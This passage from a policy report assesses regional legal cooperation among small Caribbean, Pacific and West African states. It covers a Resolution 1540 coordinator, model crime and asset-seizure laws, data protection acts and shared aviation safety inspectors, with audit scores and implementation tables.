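| Bahamas, Barbados, Dominica, Guyana, Haiti, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, Suriname | First reports by 2016 | Five sent officials to the 2019 training | None on Hamilton's count (2019) | Not recorded |

The matrix has no field for the number of licences issued or shipments stopped, and neither Hamilton's slides nor CARICOM's accounts of the programme report any. Such cases may be rare in small ports, or kept secret. Even so, the training programme dates from 2010, which is a long time to go without a publicly reported seizure of weapons-related goods.

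### Whether the coordinator made a difference

The best evidence in the programme's favour is the region's reporting record. Every state in the region had reported by December 2016, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Worldwide, 171 of the 193 UN members had reported by late 2013 (1540 Committee 2013), and 184 by about 2020, according to the Center's *UNSCR 1540 Resource Collection*. The Caribbean states had been slow to report, but all of them had done so before some states elsewhere. Saint Vincent's second report is also consistent with the programme having helped. It came in April 2020, almost 12 years after the first and seven months after Saint Vincent's officials attended the Barbados course.

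The Committee also pressed governments to report. It wanted a report from every state by the end of 2014, and its chair wrote to those that had sent none. Jamaica and Saint Vincent had sent their first reports before Hamilton was appointed. His coordination probably sped up some of the others, but nobody can say how many would have arrived without it.

The programme raised awareness of the resolution among officials across the region, and the Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Grenada and Jamaica all asked for help through the Committee. But even naming contact points took longer than planned. In 2009, governments were supposed to name them within 60 days. Ten years later, some states still had not, and one hope for the Barbados course was that it would encourage them to do so.

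The resolution led many states to set up or review their export controls, according to slides from another presentation at a Parliamentarians for Global Action event. But ten years after his appointment, Hamilton could count only two Caribbean members with relevant laws. A year later, the Committee's experts still lacked clear evidence of a measure for 31 of Jamaica's 48 border and trade entries and the same number of Saint Vincent's. Without a comparable count from 2009, it is hard to say how much the region's laws had improved since then.

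The laws that did pass suggest that a state's own need for a law mattered more than the coordinator's lack of power. Jamaica has a research reactor, and its agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to secure uranium fuel for it was published in January 2014. The nuclear act followed in June 2015, so the reactor probably mattered more than any regional workshop. In April 2016, Jamaica and VERTIC held a workshop in Kingston on legislation for chemical weapons, biological weapons and strategic trade, but the matrix of December 2020 lists no resulting act.

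Saint Vincent's newer law, from 2015, covers the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Countries that fall short of the international standards on such financing can face trouble with foreign banks, which would give a small economy a strong reason to act. Niue passed its port security act for a similar reason, when it stood to lose its shipping. Resolution 1540 is binding, but the Committee does not use its matrices to judge compliance, and a state with blank fields in its matrix loses little. A coordinator can tell ministers which law is missing, but he also needs to point to some consequence to get it onto a crowded parliamentary agenda.

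In the programme's defence, its budget was small, and the Security Council describes full implementation as a long-term task. A few donor-funded staff could hardly have drafted strategic trade acts for 14 legal systems and found people to apply them. The record is therefore better evidence of what a coordinator can achieve alone than of whether CARICOM's money was well spent, especially since most of the money came from outside CARICOM.

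### The post in 2025 and 2026

Hamilton is no longer the CARICOM coordinator. *Mr. O'Neil Hamilton*, a profile from the Centre for Biosecurity Studies, a university research centre in Barbados, describes him as the "immediate former" coordinator and the head of a UN Office on Drugs and Crime initiative on the same resolution, covering Africa, Asia and South and Central America. It names no successor. CARICOM may have abolished the post or left it vacant, and there is no public sign of a holder or a budget for it in 2025 or 2026.

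Other bodies continue some of the work. In November 2025, 12 of CARICOM's 14 sovereign members attended a workshop on the biological weapons treaty in Port of Spain. CARICOM's permanent security agency, IMPACS, spoke there on regional frameworks against biological weapons, according to *Regional Workshop on the Biological Weapons Convention in the Caribbean*, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. In December, UNODA trained Resolution 1540 contact points from 27 Latin American and Caribbean countries in Panama City. UNODA's *Training Course for UNSCR 1540 Points of Contact in Latin America* describes the course as the first comprehensive one for the wider region since 2016 and mentions no CARICOM coordinator. The European Union paid for both events.

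IMPACS is a standing agency, so it may outlast a post that depended on one well-connected person. It is less clear whether it follows up on bills and reports in each capital, as a coordinator would. The 1540 Committee's *What's New?* log for 2025 shows a new contact point for Antigua and Barbuda but no national report or request for help from any CARICOM state. National work on financing has continued. In February 2026, the *Trinidad and Tobago Proliferation Financing National Risk Assessment* (2026), by the country's Financial Intelligence Unit, examined the risk that money passing through the country could pay for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

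The Committee is poorly placed to replace a regional coordinator. It had no chair for the first five months of 2025. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a March 2026 statement to the Security Council, the British diplomat MacNaughtan said that "unwarranted objections" were still keeping the Committee's experts away from regional events, where they would normally meet the officials who write the reports.

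## Model laws: the Pacific Islands Forum and the Caribbean

A model law saves each government from writing a statute from scratch. The Pacific Islands Forum has produced model laws on terrorism and organised crime since the early 2000s, so enough time has passed to count how many parliaments enacted them and to ask whether anyone has used them.

The process has eight steps. Political leaders call for the law, a small group drafts it, and officials or ministers approve the text. Each government then adapts it to its own legal system, parliament enacts it, it comes into force, and an authority starts to apply it. When the global standard changes, someone has to revise the model, and every state that used the old version has to amend its act. A regional body can carry out the first three steps and revise the model, but each state has to do the rest itself.

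### From the Honiara Declaration to a common text

In July 1992 the leaders of what was then the South Pacific Forum adopted a declaration on law enforcement in Honiara, Solomon Islands. They wanted laws on extradition, on seizing the proceeds of crime and on mutual assistance, which means gathering evidence for another country's courts. Most members' extradition acts followed a Commonwealth scheme from before 1986. The leaders agreed that members should review these acts and, if necessary, bring new ones into force based on a UN or Commonwealth model.

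The declaration was not binding, and progress was slow. In August 2002 the leaders adopted a second one, the Nasonini Declaration, which also called for laws on terrorism, people smuggling and trafficking. They committed to finishing the Honiara laws by the end of 2003. At its August 2003 meeting, 11 years after the Honiara Declaration, the Pacific Islands Forum was still urging its island members to finish them.

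The Forum's secretariat was to set up a group of experts, with money from outside the islands, to write model legislation and help governments draft their own versions. In *Further Assistance to Combat Terrorism and Transnational Crime in Pacific Region*, Downer (2002), then Australia's foreign minister, announced up to A$150,000 for the group. The United States and New Zealand were also contributing.

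Accounts differ on when the first text appeared. RNZ's *Pacific money laundering laws under revison* refers to provisions from 2002, but the group did not yet exist when Downer made his announcement on 20 December of that year. Schloenhardt, in *Legal Frameworks to Combat Organised Crime in the Pacific Islands*, dates the first draft on organised crime to 2003, which fits the date of the announcement better. The drafters later added provisions on terrorism, and the secretariat released a fuller set in July 2007. They based the text on New Zealand's statutes, with elements from UN conventions and Security Council resolutions. The secretariat also produced model texts on drugs, weapons and sexual offences.

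Much of the pressure for these laws came from outside too. Boister, in *Regional Cooperation in the Suppression of Transnational Crime in the South Pacific*, argues that the main risk fell on Australia, New Zealand and the United States, and that island leaders largely accepted the threat as others described it. In early 2004 New Zealand's prime minister, Helen Clark, warned Pacific states of economic risks if they ignored the new rules on terrorist funds and port security. New Zealand had itself spent millions on its ports to protect its exports to the United States, and Boister thinks New Zealand was passing the same threat on to the islands.

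The islands did have some serious crime. In June 2004 police near Suva, Fiji's capital, closed a drug laboratory holding 5 kg of methamphetamine and nearly a tonne of the chemicals used to make it. The maximum sentence under Fijian law was eight years, though a bill before parliament on the day of the arrests proposed raising it to life imprisonment. But the drugs were meant for buyers in other countries, and Boister found only scattered evidence of harm in the islands.

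### Six acts from one text

By January 2020, six of the Forum's 14 island members had passed an act based on the model. The table uses Schloenhardt's account of each law. In the table, the UN convention is the 2000 Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, and the sentence shown is the maximum for taking part in an organised criminal group.

| State | Act | Joined the UN convention | Maximum sentence |
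|---|---|---|---|
| Nauru | 2004 | 2012 | 20 years |
| Vanuatu | 2005 | 2006 | 20 years |
| Kiribati | 2005 | 2005 | 15 years |
| Niue | 2006 | 2012 | 7 years |
| Tuvalu | 2009 | Not by January 2020 | Not recorded |
| Tonga | 2013 | 2014 | 25 years |

Two more countries, the Cook Islands and Samoa, put a similar offence into their general criminal law instead of passing a separate act. The Federated States of Micronesia had a bill based on the model before its congress in 2008, but it did not pass. Nola Faasau, an official at the Forum's secretariat, told RNZ in 2016 that "many" of the 14 had adapted the text. "Many" is generous unless it includes the Cook Islands and Samoa.

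In a joint programme, the Forum's secretariat and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime helped Forum members with their terrorism laws, taking the model into account (United Nations, 2007). Even so, the last of the six acts came nine years after the first.

Four of the six acts were passed before the model was released in July 2007, so those states had to work from an unfinished text. Nauru, the first to legislate, used earlier drafts and New Zealand provisions. Nauru and Vanuatu both amended their acts in 2008, and Nauru's amendment added a part on nuclear material. Tonga passed a law on transnational crime in 2005 and replaced it with the model eight years later. A small parliament that acts early may therefore have to legislate on the same subject again.

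On Schloenhardt's account, seven of the 11 island states in the UN convention had a specific offence of taking part in an organised criminal group. Fiji, the Marshall Islands and Micronesia had only general conspiracy offences, which cover any agreement to commit a crime and do not mention organised groups. Palau, which joined in 2019, had no specific offence either. Tuvalu had an act without having joined the convention, and Nauru legislated eight years before it ratified. Counting ratifications would therefore overstate the number of island states with such a law and miss Tuvalu.

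### Whether anyone used the laws

Unlike the export controls that Resolution 1540 requires, these acts need no licensing office. Police and prosecutors can apply them as soon as they are in force, so the acts should be easier to put into practice, provided that there are crimes to prosecute and officers who know the law.

Boister reviewed the Honiara programme in 2005 in *New Directions for Regional Cooperation in the Suppression of Transnational Crime*. Members had done best on extradition, mutual assistance and the seizure of criminal assets. They lagged on money laundering, financial regulation, drugs, environmental crime, terrorism, human trafficking and small arms. Members may have attended to extradition and mutual assistance first partly because these laws govern how one state helps another, so a foreign government soon notices when they are missing.

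Boister found that nobody had studied how the laws were used, and that anecdotes suggested "extremely patchy use". The Forum had no system for checking. He wanted it to measure whether each state had passed the law, whether officials applied it, and whether it affected crime. He also doubted that a sophisticated new act could do much on its own when the existing criminal code was old, the police were few and officials did not coordinate.

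About 15 years later, Schloenhardt searched for reported cases that applied the organised crime offences and found none. He suggests the laws may be largely symbolic, passed to satisfy donors and the international community.

That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Schloenhardt himself found little public evidence of organised crime in the islands, so prosecutors may have had few suitable cases. They may also prefer to charge the drug or trafficking offence, which is simpler to prove than membership of a group. Small courts also do not always publish their judgments. An unused criminal law can still be worth having if it lets a country respond to a foreign extradition request, though Schloenhardt notes that most cooperation in the region goes through informal channels.

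Boister thought that the Forum should replace its declarations with a binding regional treaty. The region had done this in 1989, when its leaders called for a ban on driftnet fishing and a convention against it followed the same year. He argued that a state with no intention of complying can sign a declaration and do nothing, but would have to publicly stay out of a treaty.

The later record gives some reason to doubt this. The UN convention is a binding treaty, but four of its 11 island members still lacked the specific offence in 2020. Boister's own account of why the islands adopted fisheries treaties may explain more than the legal form does. Fish matter directly to the islands' economies, whereas the demand for crime laws came from elsewhere.

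### When the global standard changes

In May 2016 drafters from across the Pacific met law enforcement officials in Auckland to revise the model. The main reason was a change in the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. According to RNZ, the group also discussed people who travel abroad to fight for terrorist organisations. An expert from a UN committee spoke about weapons of mass destruction, the subject of Resolution 1540, and participants heard a recommendation to strengthen the provisions on these weapons.

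A changing standard had already delayed a law in Samoa. The country had a good counter-terrorism bill in about 2010, RNZ reports, but the bill did not match the international recommendations, and parliament did not pass an act until 2014. At the time of the Auckland meeting, Vanuatu was on FATF's "grey list" of countries that it monitors more closely because of weaknesses in their controls. In 2017 Vanuatu amended its terrorism provisions for the third time in nine years, but none of the three amendments changed the part of the act on organised crime. As with Niue's port security act, outside economic pressure probably helped get the amendments passed.

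It is less clear what became of the revised model. The group planned to meet again in June 2016, before the Forum's security committee did. Schloenhardt describes the 2007 text and minor changes in 2008 but no later version. Even a finished revision would not have changed the law in the six states with acts until each state amended its own. States can avoid some of this work if their acts refer to the current version of an outside list, because updates then apply automatically. This suits a list of chemicals or banned organisations, but it suits a criminal offence much less well, since it would let people outside the country decide what counts as a crime there.

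### Data protection in the Caribbean

Caribbean governments tried using common texts for information technology law. In 2008 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, began a project called HIPCAR with CARICOM and the Caribbean Telecommunications Union. The European Union helped pay for it. HIPCAR produced model texts on data protection, electronic transactions, cybercrime and other subjects.

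The cybercrime text departed in places from the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on computer crime. For example, it made sending spam an offence, which the convention does not. A government may have good local reasons to add such an offence, but it may be unable to get help enforcing it abroad, because many countries extradite people only for conduct that is a crime under both countries' laws.

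Data protection is the better example for tracing a law from enactment to enforcement. Data protection laws control how companies and governments use personal information, and normally create a commissioner to enforce the rules. Without a commissioner, people have nobody to complain to. According to the Caribbean AI Task Force's *Toward Harmonized AI Policies and Recommendations for the Caribbean* (2026), 11 of CARICOM's 15 full members have enacted a data protection law. The region's telecommunications ministers set up the Task Force, which is a group of experts, and its list of these laws draws on surveys from 2024 and 2025.

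| Status | Members, with the year of the act |
|---|---|
| In force, with a commissioner or working office | Bahamas (2003), Barbados (2019), Jamaica (2020) |
| Partly in force | Antigua and Barbuda (2013), Trinidad and Tobago (2011; no working regulator) |
| Passed, not fully in force | Belize (2021), Guyana (2023) |
| Enacted, with no working regulator recorded | Saint Lucia (2011), Saint Kitts and Nevis (2018), Grenada (2023) |
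| Enacted, never in force | Saint Vincent and the Grenadines (2003) |
| No national act | Dominica, Haiti, Montserrat, Suriname (draft from 2020) |

Only three of the 11 have clearly reached the last stage. Barbados took about two years to bring its act into force and Jamaica about three. Trinidad and Tobago has had an act since 2011 but has brought only parts of it into force. Saint Vincent's act is more than 20 years old and has never applied to anyone.

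The Task Force does not trace the 11 laws to their sources. The Bahamas and Saint Vincent cannot have based theirs on HIPCAR, because they legislated five years before it began. The laws of Barbados and Jamaica follow the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The other seven, passed between 2011 and 2023, could have drawn on HIPCAR's text, but their timing does not prove that they did.

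The Task Force records no working regulator in any of those seven. The three laws that clearly operate are therefore an early national one and two that follow European law. This is weak evidence about the quality of HIPCAR's draft, because a commissioner needs a salary, an office and investigators whichever text creates the post, and the seven include some of CARICOM's smallest members. It does suggest that drafting was not the obstacle, since at least five of the seven had passed a law without bringing it fully into force or getting a regulator working.

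The Task Force wants harmonised data protection as a basis for regional rules on AI. By its own list, four members still need a data protection act, and at least six others have one but have yet to bring it fully into force or get a regulator working. This suggests that more of the money would have to go to implementing existing acts than to drafting new ones.

### When local changes make sense

Every government has to change a model law to some extent to fit its constitution and existing statutes. The Jamaica Gleaner reports that courts throw out laws that infringe existing ones, and Daley often blames the drafting instructions. A ministry that sends its drafter a regional text instead of instructions risks having its law thrown out too.

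Whether a change to a model law does harm depends largely on who else relies on the provision. If a country has its health ministry license fish processors while its neighbour uses the fisheries ministry, nobody abroad is affected. But changing the definition of a crime can cause problems for other states, which rely on it when they request extradition or evidence.

Small changes in wording between the Pacific acts can matter. Suppose a man joins a smuggling gang in Kiribati, knowing what it is, but does nothing for it. Kiribati's act makes it a crime to take part in such a group knowingly, and Schloenhardt reads this as covering people who play no active role. Niue kept a further condition from the model law, so a prosecutor there must also prove that the man knew his participation contributed to crime, or was reckless about it. If he fled to Niue, a court could refuse to extradite him to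 Kiribati on the ground that he had done nothing criminal under Niue's law.

Vanuatu widened the same offence by dropping the minimum of three people from the definition of a group, but narrowed it by requiring the criminal activity to be transnational. Niue's offence therefore covers a gang that steals only within one country, while Vanuatu's does not.

The maximum sentences differ even more, from seven years in Niue to 25 in Tonga, but this probably does little harm. Extradition arrangements often require an offence to carry a minimum penalty, commonly a year or two in prison, and all the recorded maximums are well above that. Each parliament can therefore fit the sentence to its own scale of punishments without making cooperation harder.

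The same wording can also have different legal effects in different countries. Under the model, a gang is an organised criminal group if it seeks profit from offences that carry a maximum of at least four years in prison. Other statutes set those maximums, and the model does not change them. If illegal logging carries a maximum of five years in one country and two in another, a gang of illegal loggers is an organised criminal group only in the first. Fixing this would mean comparing penalties across the whole criminal code, which is more work than adopting the model.

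Sometimes a country that has followed a shared model later considers a different one. In 2003 the Cook Islands became the first Pacific island country to create an organised crime offence, using the same template as its neighbours. In 2017 its government introduced a bill for a new criminal code based on Australia's. The bill might well improve the country's law as a whole, but it would also move that law away from the text the other islands share.

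Copying a model law in full also carries risks. The Task Force warns of "copy-paste governance", in which a small state adopts rules that match international principles but has no staff to run them. A country with one part-time official would do better to leave out an elaborate licensing scheme than to enact it and ignore it. But governments can describe almost any omission as adaptation. A regional body could limit this by marking which clauses must stay the same because other states rely on them, and letting each state change the rest.

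### The texts of 2026

On 28 August 2026, CARICOM's Legal Affairs Committee approved its latest model texts, a bill on the health of aquatic animals and a set of regulations on the safety of aquatic food (Cowo, 2026, *New CARICOM model aquatic food safety legislation released*). IICA, an agricultural institute, and the Caribbean Regional Fisheries Mechanism, the region's fisheries body, oversaw the drafting in a project under the European Development Fund. CARICOM's lawyers then prepared the texts for approval.

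By November the texts had gone to officials in the fisheries body's 17 members and six other jurisdictions. The recipients include French Guiana and Martinique, which are parts of France, so the drafts have to be useful under very different legal systems. Governments were still considering how to implement the texts. The fisheries body has offered to help them adapt the drafts, and its director, Marc Williams, wants them to consult the fishers, fish farmers, vendors and processors who will have to follow the rules.

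The bill and the regulations will probably move at different speeds, because the bill has to go through each parliament, while a minister can make the regulations alone if an existing act gives the power to do so. A country without such an act would face the problem that Niue had with its port regulations. Both texts have an advantage over the crime laws because IICA expects them to help members meet international trade requirements, which gives exporters a reason to press for a working inspectorate as well as an act.

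The Pacific's new model law covers the seizure of criminal assets, which the Honiara Declaration also addressed. The law firm Lexbridge developed it over two years with money from New Zealand. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, a regional body that works to FATF's standards, coordinated the work. Under the model, a court can freeze and confiscate criminal assets even if nobody has been convicted, which makes it easier to act when a suspect is abroad or dead. Because this lets courts take property from people who haven't been found guilty, some countries may need to add safeguards to satisfy their constitutions.

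Lexbridge is also preparing guidance and training to go with the model law, and the Cook Islands is the first country to tailor it with help from the project's partners. That should expose problems before other parliaments start work. The Forum's earlier model did not allow for this when Nauru legislated from a draft. FATF's standards also give governments a stronger reason to act than a declaration did. Consultation on the text closed on 12 June 2026, 34 years after the leaders in Honiara first asked for such laws.

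## Shared inspectors: regional aviation safety offices

Even with a common text, each state still has to find people who can apply it. In aviation, some small states share those people through a regional safety oversight organization (RSOO), whose inspectors work for several governments. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO), based in Vanuatu, has provided shared inspectors to ten island governments since the late 2000s.

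### What ICAO expects and how it scores it

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets standards under the Chicago Convention of 1944. The convention makes each state responsible for the safety of international aviation within its borders and of aircraft on its register. ICAO divides this duty into eight "critical elements". Five concern setting up a system: an aviation act, detailed operating regulations, an authority with staff and money, trained inspectors, and technical guidance for the inspectors. The other three concern running it: the authority must license people and companies before they operate, keep inspecting them afterwards, and get safety problems fixed.

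ICAO's auditors check a state against a long list of questions. The state's score, called effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions it satisfies. Unlike the OPCW's figures on chemical weapons laws, this score covers whether an authority operates as well as what the law contains. But it measures only the government's oversight, so a country with a low score may still have a careful airline.

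The world average score for aviation safety oversight was about 70 per cent in May 2025. The 11 Pacific small states with a score averaged about 37 per cent, according to a roadmap for improving their oversight (ICAO, 2026). Even a state with only a few flights a week needs specialists in pilot licensing, flight operations, airworthiness, airports and air navigation. Fiji and Papua New Guinea, the two Pacific states that score above the world average, each have more than 70 people for this work. Many of the others have fewer than 15, who also have to cover aviation security.

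ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2011) gives a lack of qualified experts as the main reason states fall short, and recommends pooling as a remedy. It also reports a strong correlation between states' oversight capability and their accident rates. This correlation is a good reason to improve oversight, but it is not evidence that a regional body will do so.

### Three levels of regional body

ICAO sorts RSOOs into three levels. A level 1 body advises its member states and coordinates their work. A level 2 body carries out tasks such as inspections under a binding agreement, and each state then decides whether to issue the certificate. A level 3 body can issue the certificate itself, because its member states have delegated that power to it.

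*Regional aviation safety organisations* (Ratajczyk, 2014) uses a slightly different scale from ICAO's. At level 1, a state authorises individual inspectors employed by a regional body to work under the state's own authority. At level 2, the state gives the technical work to the body itself. Level 3, as on ICAO's scale, means issuing certificates. An inspection by an inspector on loan would therefore be level 1 on Ratajczyk's scale, but could be level 2 on ICAO's.

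At the start of 2014, only three organisations in Ratajczyk's study were exercising powers at level 3: the European Union's aviation safety agency, a committee of former Soviet states, and a shared regulator, the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority. None of the 14 organisations in the study's main sample could make law.

ICAO's documents are inconsistent about PASO's level. *Basic Information about RSOOs and Other Mechanisms* (August 2025), an ICAO list, puts PASO at level 1, with some functions at level 2. The 2026 roadmap treats formal level 1 status as something PASO still has to reach. This is probably because the list records what each body reports doing, while the roadmap addresses whether members have properly delegated the work.

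### One inspection, from request to enforcement

Suppose Tuvalu's aviation authority has to decide whether to renew an airport's certificate but has nobody qualified to inspect the runway. Like every member of the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO), it has a service agreement under which it can request an inspection and pay for the work. PASO then picks someone from its roster of experienced contractors. It had no full-time inspectors of its own until late 2025, when it appointed one for airports.

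The inspector checks the airport against Tuvalu's law and ICAO's standards. For example, the inspector might check whether a new mast intrudes on the airspace that aircraft need for landing. Under Article 8(2) of PASO's treaty, which Ratajczyk cites, the inspector counts as an officer of Tuvalu's civil aviation administration during the visit, with rights at least as good as a local officer's.

PASO then sends the authority a report with the findings and recommended corrections. Tuvalu decides whether to renew the certificate, and an official there signs it. If the airport ignores the findings, Tuvalu has to impose conditions, restrict operations or take other enforcement action. PASO can advise on the options, but ICAO notes that members very rarely ask it to. Even the smallest authority therefore needs someone who understands the report and is willing to act on it, possibly against an airport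 that the government owns.

The first of two weaknesses in this arrangement is legal. A 2019 ICAO study of the region found that most of the island states' aviation acts did not allow them to delegate some oversight functions to a regional body. The treaty gives visiting inspectors a status, but Ratajczyk argues that their authority is valid inside a country only if national law also recognises it.

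The second concerns the inspectors' qualifications. A state has to show ICAO that its inspectors are competent, even when another body employs them. According to ICAO, PASO has no procedure for giving members this assurance, and members do not ask for it. A state might therefore get little credit in an audit even for a thorough inspection by an experienced contractor.

Fixing this could create more work, because each of the ten members would have to assess PASO's procedures for itself. ICAO suggests that one state could rely largely on another's assessment if the two recognise each other's systems as equivalent. PASO also has to keep its inspectors up to date with the standards. ICAO did not add PASO to the list of organisations it may invite to suitable meetings until May 2025, and PASO often lacks the staff or money to attend.

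### PASO's members and money

PASO grew out of a meeting of aviation ministers in 1998. Four governments signed its founding treaty, the Pacific Islands Civil Aviation Safety and Security Treaty, in August 2004. The treaty was ratified in June 2005, according to Scoop's *Pacific Applauded For Visionary Actions In The Aviation Field*. PASO's ten members are Papua New Guinea (by far the largest), Samoa, Tonga, Vanuatu, Solomon Islands, Kiribati, Tuvalu, Nauru, Niue and the Cook Islands. Australia, Fiji and New Zealand are associate members.

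The Asian Development Bank helped set up PASO with a series of loans, and ICAO's 2025 list includes a World Bank reform project among PASO's sources of money. Members pay annual contributions and fees for services, but some failed to pay their contributions in the early years, which caused the financial trouble that Dornan and Newton Cain described in 2014. By 2021 the region's aviation ministers thought PASO had become more stable, but according to ICAO it still needs grants from Australia and New Zealand to stay viable.

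New Zealand gave PASO NZ$4.5 million for the three years to June 2021. In September 2021 it agreed to give another NZ$9.1 million over five years, which PASO's *New Zealand five-year funding support for Pacific aviation safety and security* (2021) calls a significant increase. Because the new agreement runs longer, the yearly amount rose by only about a fifth, from NZ$1.5 million to NZ$1.82 million. That is NZ$182,000 per member a year, which might pay for one or two specialists in each country but not for a full inspectorate.

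New Zealand has since continued its support. PASO announced that the new money is for its core operations, technical help and security training, and for more expertise in quality management, regulatory oversight and legal advice. Quality management could help provide the missing proof of inspectors' competence. But continued grants postpone the question of who would pay for PASO without them.

A three-person team funded by a group of donors looked for a lasting solution, and PASO received its final report for review in February 2025. One option in ICAO's manual is an air safety charge on passengers, which would give an RSOO income that does not depend on member governments' yearly budget decisions. That income would still depend on traffic, and several of PASO's members have very little.

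There is also some disagreement about what the money is for. A key aim of the 2021 agreement was to help members manage more of their own oversight. Five years later, ICAO considers it unlikely that most of the region's small states can sustain a full national system. If ICAO is right, donors should judge PASO by the work it does for its members rather than by whether they eventually stop needing it.

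### ICAO's 2026 roadmap

The aviation ministers considered ICAO's roadmap at their fourth regional meeting, which Tuvalu hosted online on 12 May 2026, according to PASO's *Tuvalu Hosts Successful 4th Regional Aviation Ministers Meeting (RAMM4) Virtually* (2026). They endorsed it and agreed that PASO and the national authorities should work with ICAO to adopt it, according to Islands Business' *Pacific aviation ministers chart bold course for a more connected, resilient region*. The roadmap, which runs to 2030, mainly aims for PASO to work at level 2, with members that have similar laws and have formally delegated tasks to it.

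Four steps have priority. Members must accept an amended treaty, change their aviation acts so they can delegate, and align their operating regulations with each other's. PASO must also undergo a new assessment of its capabilities, planned for 2027. An assessment in 2017 found deficiencies, and PASO never reported to ICAO on what it had done about them.

The treaty is already behind schedule. Ministers endorsed the amendments in June 2022, but Nauru did not formally submit them until May 2024. Two-thirds of the ten parties, or seven, must accept the amendments. By January 2026 only Nauru and Tuvalu had done so, and in September ICAO told the region's aviation chiefs that the treaty still had too few acceptances. ICAO hopes to have it in force by the end of 2027.

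Even the amended treaty would not take PASO to level 3. It gives PASO's staff immunity, and ICAO holds that PASO cannot both take responsibility for issuing certificates and be immune from the consequences. The members would have to change the immunity clause before PASO could become a shared regulator.

Similar regulations would help even without level 3. Most PASO members have adopted New Zealand's rules, so an inspector can use much the same checklist in several countries. But many governments copied the rules without adapting them to local conditions, and did not update them when ICAO's standards changed. If each government rewrites its rules separately, inspectors will have more differences to learn. PASO is developing common checklists and procedures and has started a trial with one member. Its work on model legislation has been on hold since a workshop in May 2024, when governments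 wanted a clearer direction for it.

ICAO advises against having PASO investigate accidents, because an investigation might have to examine PASO's own inspections. It proposes agreements with existing investigators, such as Papua New Guinea's commission, and possibly a separate regional body later.

The costs in the roadmap total about $13 million. Training accounts for $8.2 million, including $6.4 million to set up a regional training centre. Reforming the members' aviation acts and regulations would cost $400,000, and accepting the treaty has no budget. The steps ICAO considers most important are therefore among the cheapest, but donors cannot carry them out. These steps need time in cabinet and parliament, which small states have often failed to find for other treaties.

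PINA's *Pacific leaders agree on plan for safer cheaper flights* (2026) describes the ministers' plan as closer to a shared roadmap than a strict rulebook, since each country still makes its own choices. That freedom probably made the plan easier to endorse. But ICAO argues that full regional cooperation will remain an aspiration without binding treaty duties, and it rates the whole roadmap at high risk of missing its timetable.

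### CASSOS and a West African body

The Caribbean's RSOO is the Caribbean Aviation Safety and Security Oversight System (CASSOS). The Banjul Accord Group's organisation (BAGASOO) does similar work in West Africa. ICAO's August 2025 list gives these details:

| Body | Members | Began operating | Sources of money | Reported level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASO | 10 Pacific island states | 2007 | Members, fees and donors | 1, with some functions at 2 |
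| CASSOS | 11 Caribbean states | 2008, after a predecessor from 2001 | Members | 1 |
| BAGASOO | Cabo Verde, Gambia, Ghana, Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone | 2010, after a predecessor from 2005 | Members, fees, donors, and sales of software and training | 1 and 2 |

CASSOS is the only one of the three for which the list shows no donor money, though its entry uses data from 2021 and may be out of date. The lack of donor money may make CASSOS more answerable to its members than PASO is, but it also limits its budget to what they are willing to pay.

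A lower level does not necessarily mean failure. Five of CASSOS's members already share the Eastern Caribbean authority, which can issue certificates for them. Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago are large enough to support more national staff than Tuvalu. These countries may mostly need advice and coordination from a second regional body.

BAGASOO has gone further on paper, with an agreement that lets a member separately delegate the power to issue certificates. Its members range from Cabo Verde, with about half a million people, to Nigeria, with more than 200 million. In principle, Nigeria's experts could help the smaller members, but the regional office may also have to compete with Nigeria for those experts.

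A BAGASOO official described this problem to Ratajczyk. Governments leave their national aviation authorities to pay the regional dues, so the authorities fund a body that competes with them for money and staff. The regional office has to offer much higher salaries because a job in a national authority is more secure.

In March 2013, three of BAGASOO's members, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, were under review by an ICAO board that handles states with serious safety oversight problems. The African Civil Aviation Commission took the fact that RSOO members were under review as a sign that the regional bodies were not yet as effective as they could be. The inference is fair but weak, because states with poor oversight have the most reason to join an RSOO, and BAGASOO had been operating for only about three years.

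### Why sharing inspectors may not save money

According to Ratajczyk, external auditors who reviewed PASO in 2007 warned that its members might need significant extra resources to achieve the improvements they wanted. Some Pacific governments had assumed that pooling would let them cut their own spending, and the auditors found this assumption behind many of their replies to ICAO's audit findings.

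A regional safety oversight organization usually works alongside national authorities without replacing them. Tuvalu can do without a full-time airport inspector, but it still needs officials to request inspections, follow up on findings and sign certificates. The regional body may also create new work, such as checking that inspectors in different countries apply the same standards.

Much richer countries have had the same experience. A 2012 study for the European Parliament found that transferring tasks to the EU's aviation agency had, with few exceptions, increased the pressure on national budgets. One reason was that some governments had to spend more to meet the new European standards. The extra spending may have improved oversight.

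Ratajczyk recommends delegating as much as possible, since duplication ends only when the regional body takes over a whole function. This makes sense for certifying a new type of aircraft, where one decision can serve many countries. It is less convincing for local work such as pilot licensing, which Ratajczyk accepts may be better left to national authorities unless the region has a single regulator. Governments are also often reluctant to hand over legal powers. PASO's members have so far accepted the cost of a regional body without giving it the authority that would let them stop doing much of the work themselves.

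### Whether members score better

The table below uses the latest scores in ICAO's roadmap, rounded to the nearest whole number. Niue belongs to PASO but does not appear in ICAO's table.

| State | Relation to PASO | Last audit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papua New Guinea | Member | 2025 | 81% |
| Samoa | Member | 2010 | 47% |
| Vanuatu | Member | 2016 | 44% |
| Tonga | Member | 2019 | 37% |
| Solomon Islands | Member | 2014 | 32% |
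| Nauru | Member | 2008 | 26% |
| Cook Islands | Member | 2013 | 4% |
| Kiribati, Tuvalu | Members | Never | None |
| Fiji | Associate | 2019 | 76% |
| Marshall Islands | None | 2010 | 42% |
| Palau | None | 2010 | 20% |
| Micronesia | None | 2010 | 17% |

The seven members with scores and the four other states both average 38.5 per cent. But Papua New Guinea and Fiji raise these averages a great deal, and ICAO credits their progress to the trained staff that each government hired itself. Without these two, the members average 31.5 per cent and the others 26 per cent. Leaving out the Cook Islands as well raises the members' average to 37 per cent, so the comparison depends too much on one state to show whether PASO helps.

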